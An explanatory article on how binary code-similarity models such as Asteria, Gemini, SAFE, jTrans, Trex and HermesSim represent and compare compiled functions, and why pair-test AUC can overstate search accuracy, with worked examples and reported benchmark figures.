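# How Obfuscation and Compiler Changes Affect Code-Similarity Models Such as Asteria, and Why Plain Functions Are Hard to Match

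## What code-similarity models do and how they are tested

A code-similarity model is a learned program that scores how likely two functions are to come from the same source code. A function is a piece of code that takes some inputs, does a job and usually returns a result. Most of these models work on binaries, the files of machine instructions that a processor runs, because people who need to compare firmware, commercial programs or malware seldom have the source code. Ul Haq and Caballero (2019), in *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity*, trace the field to 1999, when the first tools compared two versions of an executable to produce small patches. Models using neural networks first appeared in 2016. Asteria, a neural model from 2021, compares the syntax trees of functions.

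### From source code to binary

Take a short function in the language C:

```c
int clamp_length(int n) {
    if (n > 512) {
        log_error("message too long");
        return 512;
    }
    return n;
}
```

The function returns `n` unless `n` is above 512, in which case it logs an error and returns 512. A compiler translates the function's source code into instructions for one type of processor, at one of several optimisation levels (settings that trade speed against size and compile time). A linker then joins the result to the program's other functions.

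Compilation removes comments and most data types. *Revisiting Binary Code Similarity Analysis using Interpretable Feature Engineering and Lessons Learned* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) notes that a reader of the binary cannot easily tell whether a memory cell holds an integer or a string. Function names can survive in a symbol table, but many vendors delete that table before they ship the program, which is called stripping. After that, `clamp_length` is an unnamed run of instructions at some address. The number 512 and the text "message too long" normally remain. The name `log_error` remains only if that function is in a separate shared library, because the system needs the name to find it.

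Names left in a binary make its functions much easier to match. *Recall-Oriented Precise Binary-to-Source Function Matching* (2026) covers a related task, matching binary functions to source functions. Without its language-model stage, the method scored 41.86 on unstripped binaries, which keep these names, and 27.34 on stripped ones. The score is out of 100 and combines precision (the share of reported matches that are right) with recall (the share of true matches found).

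Analysis tools can rebuild some structure from the bare instructions. A decompiler recovers an abstract syntax tree (AST), a tree of the function's statements and expressions. For `clamp_length`, the tree has an `if` statement and a final `return` under its root, and the comparison, the call and `return 512` are under the `if`. Other tools divide the instructions into basic blocks, which are sequences with one entry and one exit. A direct translation of `clamp_length` has three blocks. The first compares `n` with 512 and jumps, the second calls `log_error` and returns 512, and the third returns `n`. The control-flow graph (CFG) has these blocks as nodes and the jumps as edges, and here two edges lead out of the first block. `clamp_length` calls `log_error`, so `log_error` is a callee of `clamp_length`.

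Another compiler might send both returns through a shared exit, which makes four blocks, or copy the whole body into the functions that call it. Different processor types use different instruction sets. Even on one processor, the same step can be written in several ways. For example, Ul Haq and Caballero note two x86 instructions that both set a register to zero. Kim and colleagues compiled 51 software packages in 1,352 ways and got 243,128 distinct binaries. They also warn against overstating this variety, because simple counts, such as the number of calls into and out of a function, stay largely similar across processor types.

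Obfuscation makes a program's code harder to analyse without changing what the program does. For example, a tool might give `clamp_length` an extra branch that never runs. The CFG would then have more blocks, but the function would still return the same output for every input.

Functions compiled from the same source function are homologous, even if they look different. *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem* (Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues, 2022) uses this as its definition of "similar". The definition is more practical than "does the same thing" because a researcher who compiled the code knows which functions match, while no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically.

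### From function to score

Most current models turn each function into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and compare the lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but suppose a model uses two and represents an x86 build of `clamp_length` as (3, 4), an ARM build as (4, 3) and an unrelated function as (5, 0). The cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, for the two builds and 15/25, or 0.60, for the x86 build and the unrelated function.

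Training is what puts homologous functions close together. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *jTrans*, describe a typical method. They show the model a function, a homologous one and an unrelated one, and compute a penalty:

penalty = max(0, margin − score of the homologous pair + score of the unrelated pair)

With a margin of 0.5, the penalty in the example above is 0.5 − 0.96 + 0.60 = 0.14. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, which reaches zero once the homologous pair scores at least 0.5 higher than the other pair.

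Some models compare two functions by processing them together instead of embedding each one separately. Marcelli and colleagues point out that such a model must run against every function in the collection for each new query. With embeddings, the slow step happens once per function, and the comparisons afterwards are fast.

### Uses, and the errors that hurt them

The user sets a threshold to turn a similarity score into a verdict. With a threshold of 0.80, the model labels a homologous pair that scores 0.74 as different (a false negative) and an unrelated pair that scores 0.83 as the same (a false positive). How much each error matters depends on the task.

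The most common use of code similarity is vulnerability search, which 15 of the 61 approaches in Ul Haq and Caballero's survey demonstrated. Programmers copy code, and a copied bug stays in the copy after the original is fixed. *Code is not Natural Language* (He, Weng and Chen, 2023) describes an analyst who has some known vulnerable functions and wants to know whether any router contains them. The analyst scores them against every function in the routers' firmware and examines the closest matches. A false negative leaves a vulnerable device in service without anyone knowing, while a false positive wastes some of the analyst's time. False negatives are therefore the more serious error for this use, unless there are too many false positives for the analyst to check.

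Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, searched for 54 known vulnerable functions among 3,676,923 functions from 58 firmware images. With their best pair of tools, the top ten candidates for each query had a precision of 77.4% but a recall of only 48.7%. Taking the top fifty instead raised recall to 91.9% but cut precision to 45.0%. Three experts inspected more than 10,000 functions over more than 300 hours to establish which matches were true. Of 500 confirmed homologous functions, only 280 were vulnerable, since a true match may come from a patched version or from one older than the bug.

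Analysts also use similarity to sort malware into families. For this task, a false positive is probably more harmful than a missed match. Samples from the same family tend to share many functions, so if one match is missed, others usually still connect them. But a false match on a common routine can link two unrelated families. The risk depends on how many matches the grouping method requires. Missed matches matter more when analysts check a new file against known malware, because they can let the malware through.

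Copy detection looks for stolen code and breaches of open-source licences. A match may lead to an accusation, so false positives are the errors to avoid. A match on a function as plain as `clamp_length` would be poor evidence, because two programmers could easily write it independently.

### The pair test and the search test

Models are hard to compare at a fixed threshold because the best threshold varies between them. In Shi and colleagues' firmware search, it was 0.49 for one tool, 0.79 for another and 0.98 for a third. *ORCAS* (2025), a study of similarity under obfuscation, avoids measuring accuracy at a single threshold for this reason.

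In a pair test, the researcher gives the model a set of homologous and unrelated pairs and usually reports the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a random homologous pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair. Suppose two homologous pairs score 0.95 and 0.74, and two unrelated pairs score 0.83 and 0.30. The homologous pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons (all except 0.74 against 0.83), so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

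In a search test, the model gets one query and a pool of candidates, and must rank the true match first. Suppose that in four searches the true match comes 1st, 1st, 2nd and 10th. Recall@1, the share of searches in which it comes first, is 2/4, or 0.50. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank, so a true match ranked below first still earns partial credit. Here it is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.65. Some studies count anything below tenth place as zero.

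Most of the uses above are searches, where a model with a high AUC can still rank many wrong functions above the true match. If the pool resembles the unrelated pairs of the pair test, the average number of wrong functions ranked above the true match is (1 − AUC) × the number of unrelated functions in the pool. At an AUC of 0.99, that average is one with 100 unrelated functions and 100 with 10,000. A few queries with very poor rankings may account for most of the average, in which case the model still ranks the true match first in most searches, but AUC alone is not enough to determine this.

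Marcelli and colleagues ran both tests on the same models and found that many had similar AUCs but very different ranking scores. In their hardest setting, processor, compiler and optimisation level could all differ, and each search included only 100 unrelated functions. One version of SAFE, which treats instructions like words in a sentence, had an AUC of 0.83 and a Recall@1 of 0.09, while a graph neural network that used only the shape of the CFG had an AUC of 0.82 and a Recall@1 of 0.29.

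Larger pools make the search harder. Wang and colleagues found that, on a single dataset, SAFE's Recall@1 fell from 84.3% in a pool of 32 to 24.6% in a pool of 10,000. They note that earlier studies had mostly used pools of 10 to 200, and some had used a pool of two. When Shi and colleagues increased the pool from 10,000 to 100,000 candidates, MRR fell by 2.1 to 15.1 percentage points for every tool they tried. A Recall@1 figure therefore means little without the pool size, and even 100,000 is small compared with the millions of functions in a real firmware search.

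Test scores also depend on which functions are included. Marcelli and colleagues discarded every function with fewer than five basic blocks, a common practice, which removed 18.2 million of their 26.8 million functions. Shi and colleagues applied the same rule and went from 27.8 million functions to 7.3 million. Both studies would have excluded `clamp_length`, which has three blocks. Their scores therefore don't cover the short functions that make up most of a program.

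### Three sources of change

Two homologous functions can differ because of ordinary compilation or deliberate obfuscation, and each case needs separate evidence. Most published tests cover only ordinary compilation, where the differences come from a change of compiler version, optimisation level or processor. Good results on these tests do not automatically carry over to obfuscated code, and Shi and colleagues say they have not verified whether theirs do.

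The second source is obfuscation applied without regard to the model. Companies use it to protect their code and malware authors use it to avoid detection, often with off-the-shelf tools that apply the same kinds of change to every program. *EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) tests obfuscation separately from compilation, using a dataset in which only the obfuscation varies. The benchmark also includes programs that different people wrote to solve the same problem. These programs behave the same way but share no source code, so they are not homologous, and failing to match them does not count as an error here.

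The third source is a change that someone chooses to fool a particular model. *Fool Me If You Can* (Kim et al., 2026) assumes an adversary who cannot see inside the model but can submit binaries and observe its decisions. The change itself may be ordinary. Junk instructions are plain obfuscation when a tool adds them to every function, but they become an attack when someone picks them for their effect on the model's output. A test with standard obfuscators measures a model's average performance over changes chosen without regard to the model, whereas an adversary looks for the worst case, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence of how the model will perform against an adversary.

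## How Asteria compares two functions

In *Asteria*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) built a model for ordinary compilation in which only the processor type changes. They wanted to find known vulnerable functions in the firmware of routers and other connected devices, which use several types of processor.

Asteria recovers an AST from each function, replaces every node with a numeric label, rearranges the result into a binary tree and turns that tree into an embedding. It then scores how similar the two embeddings are and lowers the score if the functions call different numbers of other functions.

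### From machine code to a labelled tree

The paper's example is `histsizesetfn`, which sets the size of the command history in the shell zsh. Without a parameter that it ignores, the source code is:

```c
void histsizesetfn(long v) {
    if (v < 1)
        histsiz = 1;
    else
        histsiz = v;
    resizehistents();
}
```

The x86 build has four basic blocks, because the processor has to jump to one assignment or the other. The ARM build has only one block, because some ARM instructions take effect only when a condition holds, so the compiler needed no jumps. A model that compares CFGs would have to match a graph of four nodes with a single node.

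The AST changes much less. Yang and colleagues used the commercial analysis tool IDA Pro and its decompiler, which recovers this tree from the x86 build:

```
block
├── if
│   ├── less-or-equal
│   │   ├── variable
│   │   └── number
│   ├── block
│   │   └── assignment
│   │       ├── variable
│   │       └── number
│   └── block
│       └── assignment
│           ├── variable
│           └── variable
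└── return
    └── call
        └── number
```

It is close to the source code but not identical. The test `v < 1` has become `v <= 0`, and the function now returns the result of its last call, although the original returns nothing. The ARM tree also has 16 nodes, but it tests whether `v` is greater than 0, so the two assignments are in the opposite order.

Asteria's comparison depends on the decompiler, so an error in decompilation changes the tree. The 2021 version could not process MIPS binaries because the decompiler did not support them. This limits its use on firmware, since MIPS was one of the main processor types in the firmware that Shi and colleagues searched.

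Next, Asteria replaces each node with one of about 43 labels. Nine of them stand for statements, such as 1 for `if`, 2 for a block and 6 for `return`. Labels 10 to 17 cover assignments, 18 to 23 comparisons and 24 to 34 arithmetic. The remaining labels cover variables, numbers, strings, calls and a few other expressions. The root of the tree above becomes a 2, with a 1 and a 6 under it, and both assignments become 10.

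The encoder needs a tree in which no node has more than two children, but an AST node can have any number. Asteria therefore rearranges the tree so that each node's first child becomes its left child and its next sibling becomes its right child. In the rearranged tree for `histsizesetfn`, the root has `if` on its left and nothing on its right. The `if` node has the comparison on its left and `return`, formerly its sibling, on its right. The rearrangement is reversible, so it loses no information.

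### Encoding the tree from the bottom up

A neural network called a Tree-LSTM turns the labelled tree into an embedding. An ordinary LSTM (long short-term memory) processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier items. A Tree-LSTM works from the bottom of a tree to the top and, at each node, combines the memories of that node's children.

Every node produces two lists of numbers. Its cell state, c, is the memory of the node and everything below it. Its hidden state, h, is a filtered version of that memory. The calculation starts from e, a list of 16 numbers that represents the node's label, and from the states of the left and right children (marked l and r):

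```
left forget gate     f_l = σ(W_f e + U_ll h_l + U_lr h_r + b_f)
right forget gate    f_r = σ(W_f e + U_rl h_l + U_rr h_r + b_f)
input gate           i   = σ(W_i e + U_il h_l + U_ir h_r + b_i)
output gate          o   = σ(W_o e + U_ol h_l + U_or h_r + b_o)
new content          u   = tanh(W_u e + U_ul h_l + U_ur h_r + b_u)
cell state           c   = i ⊙ u + f_l ⊙ c_l + f_r ⊙ c_r
hidden state         h   = o ⊙ tanh(c)
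```

Training sets the matrices W and U and the lists b. The sigmoid function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Two of the four gates, the forget gates, control how much of each child's memory the node keeps. Each depends on both children, so the left branch can affect how much of the right branch's memory is kept. The network then forms new content, u, from the label and the children's hidden states, and the input gate controls how much of u is added to the memory. The output gate controls how much of the resulting memory goes into the hidden state.

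Suppose each list has a single entry. A node has new content of 0.5 and an input gate of 0.9. Its left child has a cell state of 0.6 and a forget gate of 0.8, and its right child has 0.7 and 0.1. The node therefore keeps 80% of the left child's cell state and 10% of the right child's. Its new cell state is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.00. With an output gate of 0.5, its hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(1.00), or about 0.38.

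When a node has no children, Asteria uses zeros for the missing child states, so the result depends only on the node's label. In `histsizesetfn`, the 0 in the comparison and the 1 in the first assignment get identical states because both are labeled "number".

The network works upwards to the root, whose hidden state is the embedding of the whole function. Yang and colleagues chose this form of Tree-LSTM because it accounts for the order of a node's children. Another common form adds the children together, which loses the order of the statements. Keeping the order can make matching harder, since the x86 and ARM trees of `histsizesetfn` have their assignments in opposite orders. The model has to learn from its training pairs that such trees can still match.

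### Comparing the trees and counting the callees

Asteria runs the same Tree-LSTM, with the same parameters, on both functions. This arrangement is known as a Siamese network. If N1 and N2 are the two embeddings, the similarity of the ASTs is the second of the two numbers that this formula produces:

softmax(σ([|N1 − N2|, N1 ⊙ N2] × W))

The square brackets join two lists end to end, one with the absolute differences between the embeddings and one with their products. Another learned matrix, W, reduces the joined list to two numbers, one for "different" and one for "same". Softmax turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. For example, −1 and 2 become 0.05 and 0.95, so the similarity is 0.95.

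The printed formula cannot produce all the scores in the paper. If σ first limits both numbers to between 0 and 1, softmax can return at most e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, but some reported scores are 1. The program presumably applies σ earlier or leaves it out.

Many other models compare two functions by taking the cosine of their embeddings. Yang and colleagues also tried this, but it gave a lower AUC than the learned comparison, which reached 0.981.

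The last step brings in information from outside the AST. Let C1 and C2 be the numbers of callees of the two functions. Asteria multiplies the AST similarity by

e^(−|C1 − C2|)

which is 1 if the counts are equal, 0.37 if they differ by one and 0.14 if they differ by two. The reasoning is that homologous functions usually call the same number of functions whatever the processor. An exception is inlining, in which the compiler copies a callee's body into its caller and the call disappears. Compilers mostly do this with small functions, so Asteria ignores callees below a certain number of instructions.

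In their firmware search, Yang and colleagues accepted a match only if it scored at least 0.84. A pair whose callee counts differ can score at most 0.37, even if the ASTs are identical, so the search in effect requires equal callee counts. It misses a true match if one compiler inlines a single larger callee and the other does not.

There is good evidence that the callee count is useful when only the processor changes. *Asteria-Pro* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested how well single features separate homologous functions from unrelated ones. It compared each of 1,000 functions with its builds for other processors and with 20,000 random candidates. A threshold on callee count that kept 99.6% of the homologous pairs let through only 11.1% of the unrelated ones. The test used a gentler formula, based on the relative difference between the counts,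 so the result supports using the count more than it supports the exponential penalty.

### What the labels leave out

Only the labels and the shape of the tree reach the Tree-LSTM. All variables have the same label, so the embedding doesn't distinguish one variable from another. Asteria also discards the names of callees, even where the binary still has them, and only the number of callees affects the score. The labels record that a constant or string was present but not its value, which is probably the most serious loss.

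Two functions with the same labelled tree therefore have the same embedding. For example, `clamp_length` from the previous section limits its input to 512 and logs "message too long". A second function might limit its input to 4,096 and log "name too long". The two should decompile to trees with the same shape and labels, and each calls one function. Asteria would give them the same score against any query, so the score would not distinguish the true match from the other function. An analyst could quickly tell them apart by either the number or the text.

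Yang and colleagues removed constants and strings because these can take unlimited values, while a list of labels must be finite. They warn that the remaining information "may be relatively incomplete and may cause false positives". They suggest adding a second embedding for constants and strings, which would need more computing time.

In the 2023 feature test, numeric constants alone, with no neural network, had an AUC of 0.940. Strings alone had an AUC of only 0.773 because many functions contain no strings. But when two functions have the same strings, Yang and colleagues consider them very likely to be homologous.

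Constants and strings matter most when the tree is small, because small trees have fewer ways to differ. In the 2021 study, 48.6% of the ASTs measured from the OpenSSL encryption library had fewer than 20 nodes. `histsizesetfn`, with 16 nodes, is also in this range. The callee term often doesn't help distinguish such small functions. For example, all functions that call nothing have the same callee count.

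### Training and the 2021 results

To train the model, Yang and colleagues compiled 260 open-source packages for four processor types: x86, its 64-bit version x64, ARM and PowerPC. They formed 1,022,616 pairs of functions from different processor types, and labelled a pair as homologous if both functions had the same name in the same program. They discarded ASTs with fewer than five nodes. They used four fifths of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. The Tree-LSTM trained on the ASTs alone, without the callee term.

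One compiler, gcc 5.4.0, built all the programs with default settings. Training therefore taught Asteria to handle a change of processor, but gave it little exposure to how a change of compiler or optimisation level alters a tree. The study did not test obfuscation either.

The main comparison used 95,078 pairs from OpenSSL, again built with default settings for the four processor types. At a false-positive rate of 5%, Asteria matched 93.2% of the homologous pairs, while Gemini, a 2017 model that encodes the CFG with a graph neural network, matched 55.2%. This is strong evidence that Asteria distinguishes homologous pairs from random unrelated ones across processors much better than Gemini does.

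The researchers then searched 5,979 firmware images for seven known vulnerable functions from OpenSSL, the download tools libcurl and wget, and the file server vsftpd. The threshold of 0.84 left 924 candidates. The researchers checked these manually and confirmed 75 of them (8%) as vulnerable, including every candidate with a score of exactly 1. Some of the other 849 may have been homologous functions from different versions of the same software, because the researchers generally required the version to match before confirming a candidate. They did not report how many vulnerable functions the search missed.

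Accuracy was much higher at the top of the ranking than across the whole candidate list. For the ten highest-ranked results, Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.7% for Asteria and 20% for Gemini. Gemini ranked most of the vulnerable functions below 10,000. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they come from only seven queries.

### Why a strong pair test can hide a weak search

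A false-positive rate of 5% produces many false matches when the pool of unrelated functions is large. If a pool of 10,000 functions contains one true match, about 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 unrelated functions pass the threshold. The true match passes 93.2% of the time, so fewer than one in 500 of the reported functions is correct.

In the OpenSSL test, 37,541 pairs were homologous and 57,537 were unrelated. At the same error rates, Asteria would report about 35,000 correct matches and 2,900 false ones, so 92% of its reported matches would be right. This percentage is higher than in the search because true matches are far more common in the test, not because the model is better at telling functions apart.

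An analyst can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. If the model still found 93.2% of the true matches, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the reports in the pool of 10,000 to be correct. The OpenSSL test contains too few unrelated pairs to measure such a low rate accurately, because the whole test would produce only about five false positives.

The firmware search compared seven queries against about 2.4 million functions, which required nearly 17 million comparisons. The 849 unconfirmed candidates were only 0.005% of those comparisons, a thousand times lower than 5%, but they outnumbered the confirmed candidates by eleven to one.

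In 2023, Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their earlier tests did not match the way analysts search for vulnerabilities, and that Asteria "suffers from high false positives". They ran a new pair test and a search test, in which each query had one true match compiled for another processor type and 10,000 unrelated functions. They tested Gemini, SAFE, Trex, which trains partly on records of running code, and Diaphora, which compares ASTs without a neural network. The table gives averages over the processor combinations that each model supports.

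| Model | AUC (pair test) | MRR (search) | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteria | 0.997 | 0.734 | 0.657 | 0.877 |
| Gemini | 0.977 | 0.334 | 0.266 | 0.488 |
| SAFE | 0.863 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Trex | 0.849 | 0.310 | 0.192 | 0.579 |
| Diaphora | 0.415 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.026 |

Asteria's AUC is almost perfect, but it ranks the wrong function first in about a third of searches. Gemini's AUC is only 0.02 lower, yet it ranks the wrong function first in nearly three quarters of them. SAFE has a slightly higher AUC than Trex but is almost useless for search. All of these results are for gcc 5.4.0, and Asteria's search scores fall much further when the compiler changes.

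If the two tests used similar sets of unrelated functions, an AUC of 0.997 means that about 0.003 × 10,000 = 30 wrong functions rank above the true match on average. But the true match comes first in most of Asteria's searches, so a minority of bad searches must account for most of that average. In 12.3% of searches the true match is outside the top ten, where an analyst who reads only the top ten results would miss it. To produce an overall average of 30, those searches would need an average of roughly 200 or more wrong functions above the true match.

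*Understanding the AI-powered Binary Code Similarity Detection* (2024) offers an explanation for the gap between the two kinds of test. Two functions picked at random usually have little in common, so a model can easily give them a low score. Most of the unrelated pairs in a pair test are like this, which raises the AUC. A search also includes many functions unlike the query, but they rank too low to affect the result. The result depends on the few functions that most resemble the query, and a larger pool is likely to contain more of them.

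The 2023 feature test shows that even a simple method can score well on random pairs. Counting the AST nodes of each type, with no learning and no information about how the nodes connect, gave an AUC of 0.978. This is about the same as Gemini's AUC in the table, although the two figures come from different tests. However, a threshold that kept 99.6% of the homologous pairs also kept 47% of the unrelated ones.

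A fixed threshold can also fail because the right value can vary between queries. The 2024 study saw this with Gemini-skip, a version of Gemini that learns its instruction features. For one vulnerability, seven true matches scored between 0.80 and 0.93. For another, the top ten results all scored above 0.9 and none was a true match, so no single threshold would have worked for both. The study did not run this search with Asteria, but Asteria also used one threshold, 0.84, for every query.

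Search tests can also overstate a model's accuracy if the pool includes exact copies of the query. In the 2024 study, BinaryAI-bert2, which combines a language model with a graph network, ranked a correct function first in 99.8% of searches on a single processor type, but in only 28.6% after the researchers removed exact copies. The 2023 test of Asteria avoided this problem because the true match always came from another processor type.

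The 2024 study gives no ranking scores for Asteria because a single search among 100,000 functions took several hours. Comparing two embeddings took only 8 billionths of a second in the 2021 paper, but Asteria must first decompile each function and encode its tree. The trees differ in shape, which makes it difficult to process many at once. In the 2023 test, a search among 10,000 functions took 1,890 seconds on average, and most of that was preparation that an analyst could do once and store. At the same speed, a search among 100,000 functions would take a little over five hours.

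Asteria's lead over Gemini also means less than it did in 2021. When Shi and colleagues tested five tools across processor types with a pool of 10,000 functions, Gemini had a Recall@1 of 4.6%, while HermesSim, a graph model from 2024, reached 93.6%. They did not test Asteria. Its 65.7% comes from a different set of functions, on which Gemini scored 26.6%, so the two studies cannot show whether Asteria is behind HermesSim, or by how much.

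## What other models read from a function

Asteria cannot distinguish `clamp_length` from the similar function, here called `clamp_name`, that limits its input to 4,096 and logs "name too long". Other models use different descriptions of a function, and some of those descriptions differ between these two functions.

Most of these models work from the instructions, not from a decompiled tree. A simplified x64 build of `clamp_length` has eight:

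```
      cmp   edi, 512         ; compare n with 512
      jle   L2               ; if n is not above 512, go to L2
      lea   rdi, [message]   ; load the address of the text
      call  log_error
      mov   eax, 512         ; the result is 512
      ret
L2:   mov   eax, edi         ; the result is n
      ret
```

`edi`, `rdi` and `eax` are registers, small storage locations inside the processor. The compiled `clamp_name` would have 4,096 in place of both 512s, and it would contain the address of a different text.

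A model that treats instructions like words needs a fixed vocabulary, but a 32-bit number alone can take more than four billion values. Many models therefore replace numbers, addresses and strings with placeholders, a step known as normalisation. This also removes details that change between builds, such as addresses, but some of the removed details would help distinguish unrelated functions.

### Block statistics on the control-flow graph

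Genius (2016) and Gemini (2017) describe each basic block by a few statistics and keep the jumps between blocks. *Neural Network-based Graph Embedding for Cross-Platform Binary Code Similarity Detection* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2017) lists six statistics that both models use: the block's strings, numeric constants, calls, arithmetic instructions, transfer instructions and total instructions. Genius adds two measures of the block's place in the graph. Gemini keeps only one of these, the number of offspring, because it takes less computation. The middle block of `clamp_length` has one string, one numeric constant, one call and four instructions.

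Genius compares this graph with a "codebook" of 16 representative graphs, chosen by clustering the training data, and uses the 16 similarity scores as the graph's embedding. Each comparison is slow because it has to pair up the blocks of two graphs, and building the codebook took more than a week.

Gemini uses a neural network instead. Every block starts with a list of 64 zeros, and the network updates all the lists five times:

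new list = tanh(W₁x + σ(sum of the neighbours' lists))

Here x holds the block's own statistics, W₁ is a learned matrix and σ is a small two-layer network (not the sigmoid of the previous section). After the first round, a block's list depends only on its own statistics. After the second it also depends on those of neighbouring blocks, and after the fifth on those of blocks up to four edges away. Gemini then adds up all the blocks' lists and multiplies the total by another learned matrix to get the function's embedding. Training pushes the cosine of two embeddings towards 1 for homologous functions and −1 for unrelated ones.

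Xu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.971 for Gemini and 0.913 for Genius on OpenSSL functions. Gemini also produced embeddings at least 2,400 times faster.

Neither model has a limit on function length, but the statistics are coarse. An addition and a subtraction both count as arithmetic, and the order of instructions within a block has no effect. Gemini represents each block with only seven numbers, so constants and strings are presumably included as counts. In that case, Gemini can't distinguish `clamp_length` from `clamp_name` any better than Asteria can.

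### Instruction sequences

SAFE drops the graph and reads the instructions in order. Massarelli, Di Luna and colleagues (2018), in *SAFE*, first gave each distinct instruction, including its operands, a list of 100 numbers. They used word2vec, a method that learns such lists for words from the words that tend to appear nearby. A recurrent network then passes over the sequence in both directions and produces a summary h of each instruction in its context. The last step is attention, which gives each summary a weight a and adds them up:

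b = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₘhₘ

The network computes the weights, which sum to 1, from the summaries, so it can learn to emphasise the most informative instructions. SAFE forms ten such sums, each with different weights. A final network reduces them to an embedding of 100 numbers, and SAFE compares embeddings by cosine similarity.

SAFE replaces memory addresses with one placeholder and numbers above 5,000 with another. It keeps the limits 512 and 4,096, so its inputs for `clamp_length` and `clamp_name` differ, but it would replace limits of 8,192 and 16,384 with the same placeholder. The text of the two log messages is lost, since the instructions contain only their addresses. A difference in the input may have little effect on the embedding, and SAFE's poor search scores in the previous section suggest that keeping small constants is not enough.

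BinShot also reads a plain sequence. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Uhm and colleagues note that it treats each instruction as one token (a word or other unit of input) and does not use the CFG. BinShot builds on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT is a Transformer, a type of network that updates the list of numbers for each token using information from all the other tokens.

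*UniASM* (Gu, Shu and Hu, 2022) describes another Transformer with one token per instruction. The model replaces every number with the same placeholder, so `cmp edi, 512` and `cmp edi, 4096` become the same token. It also merges all conditional jumps into one kind, which removes the difference between "jump if equal" and "jump if greater". Without such merging, whole-instruction tokens would produce a huge vocabulary. In tests on their own model, Gu and colleagues found whole-instruction tokens worked better than smaller ones.

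jTrans splits instructions into smaller tokens, one for the operation and one for each operand. Wang and colleagues replaced constants, strings and the names of internal functions with placeholders but kept the names of external functions, which change less often between versions of a program. The jTrans inputs for `clamp_length` and `clamp_name` are therefore the same. If `log_error` is in a shared library, however, jTrans can distinguish both from a similar function that calls something else.

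jTrans mainly adds a way to represent jumps. A Transformer normally adds together two lists of numbers for each token, one for the token and one for its position in the sequence. jTrans represents a jump's destination with the same list it uses for the position of the instruction the jump leads to. This links the `jle` in `clamp_length` directly to `mov eax, edi`, despite the four instructions between them. In the first stage of training, jTrans is trained to predict hidden tokens and hidden jump destinations. It predicted the right destination 92.9% of the time, out of 512 possible positions. A version without jump information had a Recall@1 about 7.3% lower on average, so the links help, but the sequence alone carries most of the useful information.

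### Random walks and short executions

Instructions do not always run in the order they appear in a file. In `clamp_length`, the last two instructions never run after the call to `log_error`. Asm2Vec (2019) therefore takes random walks through the CFG and reads the instructions along each one. In this function, one possible walk visits the first and second blocks, and another visits the first and third.

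Asm2Vec learns from these sequences with PV-DM, a method designed for documents. It gives each function its own list of numbers and adjusts the list until, together with the neighbouring tokens, it helps predict the tokens in the walks. The training needs no labelled pairs of homologous functions. Massarelli and colleagues point out that Asm2Vec handles only one processor type and needs the names of library functions, which a stripped binary may lack if the libraries are built into it.

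It is unclear how much the walks contribute. Gu and colleagues tried random walks in UniASM and found that they worked about as well as plain file order, which takes less computation because it requires no CFG. But UniASM is a Transformer and can relate distant instructions anyway, so walks may matter more to a simpler method such as PV-DM.

Trex uses actual execution, but only in training. *TREX* (Pei, Xuan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two instructions that refer to the memory addresses `eax+4` and `eax+eax*2`. When `eax` is 2, both addresses are 6. This is obvious from the values but not from the text of the instructions.

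Pei and colleagues collected such values by running each training function on its own, with random numbers in its registers. They filled memory with random contents wherever the function tried to read it, and skipped any jump or call that led outside the function. They ran each function three times with different random values and called the records "micro-traces". Many of the recorded states could never occur in the real program. Comparing the traces directly would also produce false matches, because two unrelated functions may both reject random input and stop early. Trex instead learns what individual instructions do, by training to fill in hidden instructions and values in a trace.

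In the second stage, Trex trains on pairs of functions without any traces. It averages the lists for a function's tokens, passes the average through a small network and compares the resulting embeddings by their cosine. Matching therefore doesn't require running the functions, which saves a lot of time. Removing the recorded values from the first stage lowered the AUC by 7.2%, so the model seems to learn something from them that it doesn't learn from the instructions alone.

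Trex moves each number out of the instruction and into a parallel sequence of values, where a small network reads it byte by byte. This avoids a huge vocabulary without discarding the number. But when Trex matches functions, the parallel sequence appears to contain only dummy values. If so, constants help Trex only during training, and it cannot use them to distinguish `clamp_length` from `clamp_name`.

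### Graphs of data and control dependence

He et al. object to treating code as natural language. A compiler can often swap two neighbouring instructions, or use another register, without changing what the function does. A Transformer receives a different input in each case and must learn from examples that the difference is irrelevant. One extra instruction at the start also shifts the position of everything after it.

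Their model, HermesSim, represents a function as a graph with no positions and no registers. The construction has three steps:

1. Make each instruction a node and add three kinds of edges. Data edges run from the instruction that produces a value to those that use it. Control edges record which instructions a branch leads to. Effect edges record an order that the program must respect, such as writing to a memory location before reading from it.
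2. Split each instruction into its operation and operands, and connect these by edges too.
3. Delete the registers and stack slots (temporary storage in memory), and connect whatever produced each value directly to whatever uses it.

For `clamp_length`, the comparison becomes a node with two inputs, the parameter `n` and the number 512. It no longer matters that `n` was in `edi`. A graph neural network then turns the graph into an embedding. Because numbers remain as nodes, the graphs of `clamp_length` and `clamp_name` differ.

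He et al. tested each step while keeping the rest of the model nearly unchanged. The processor, compiler and optimisation level could all vary, and the pool had 10,000 functions.

| Representation | Recall@1 |
|---|---|
| CFG with block statistics | 32.0% |
| CFG with learned block embeddings | 33.7% |
| Data edges only | 37.4% |
| Data and control edges | 38.6% |
| Data, control and effect edges | 40.1% |
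| The same, with instructions split into parts | 41.3% |
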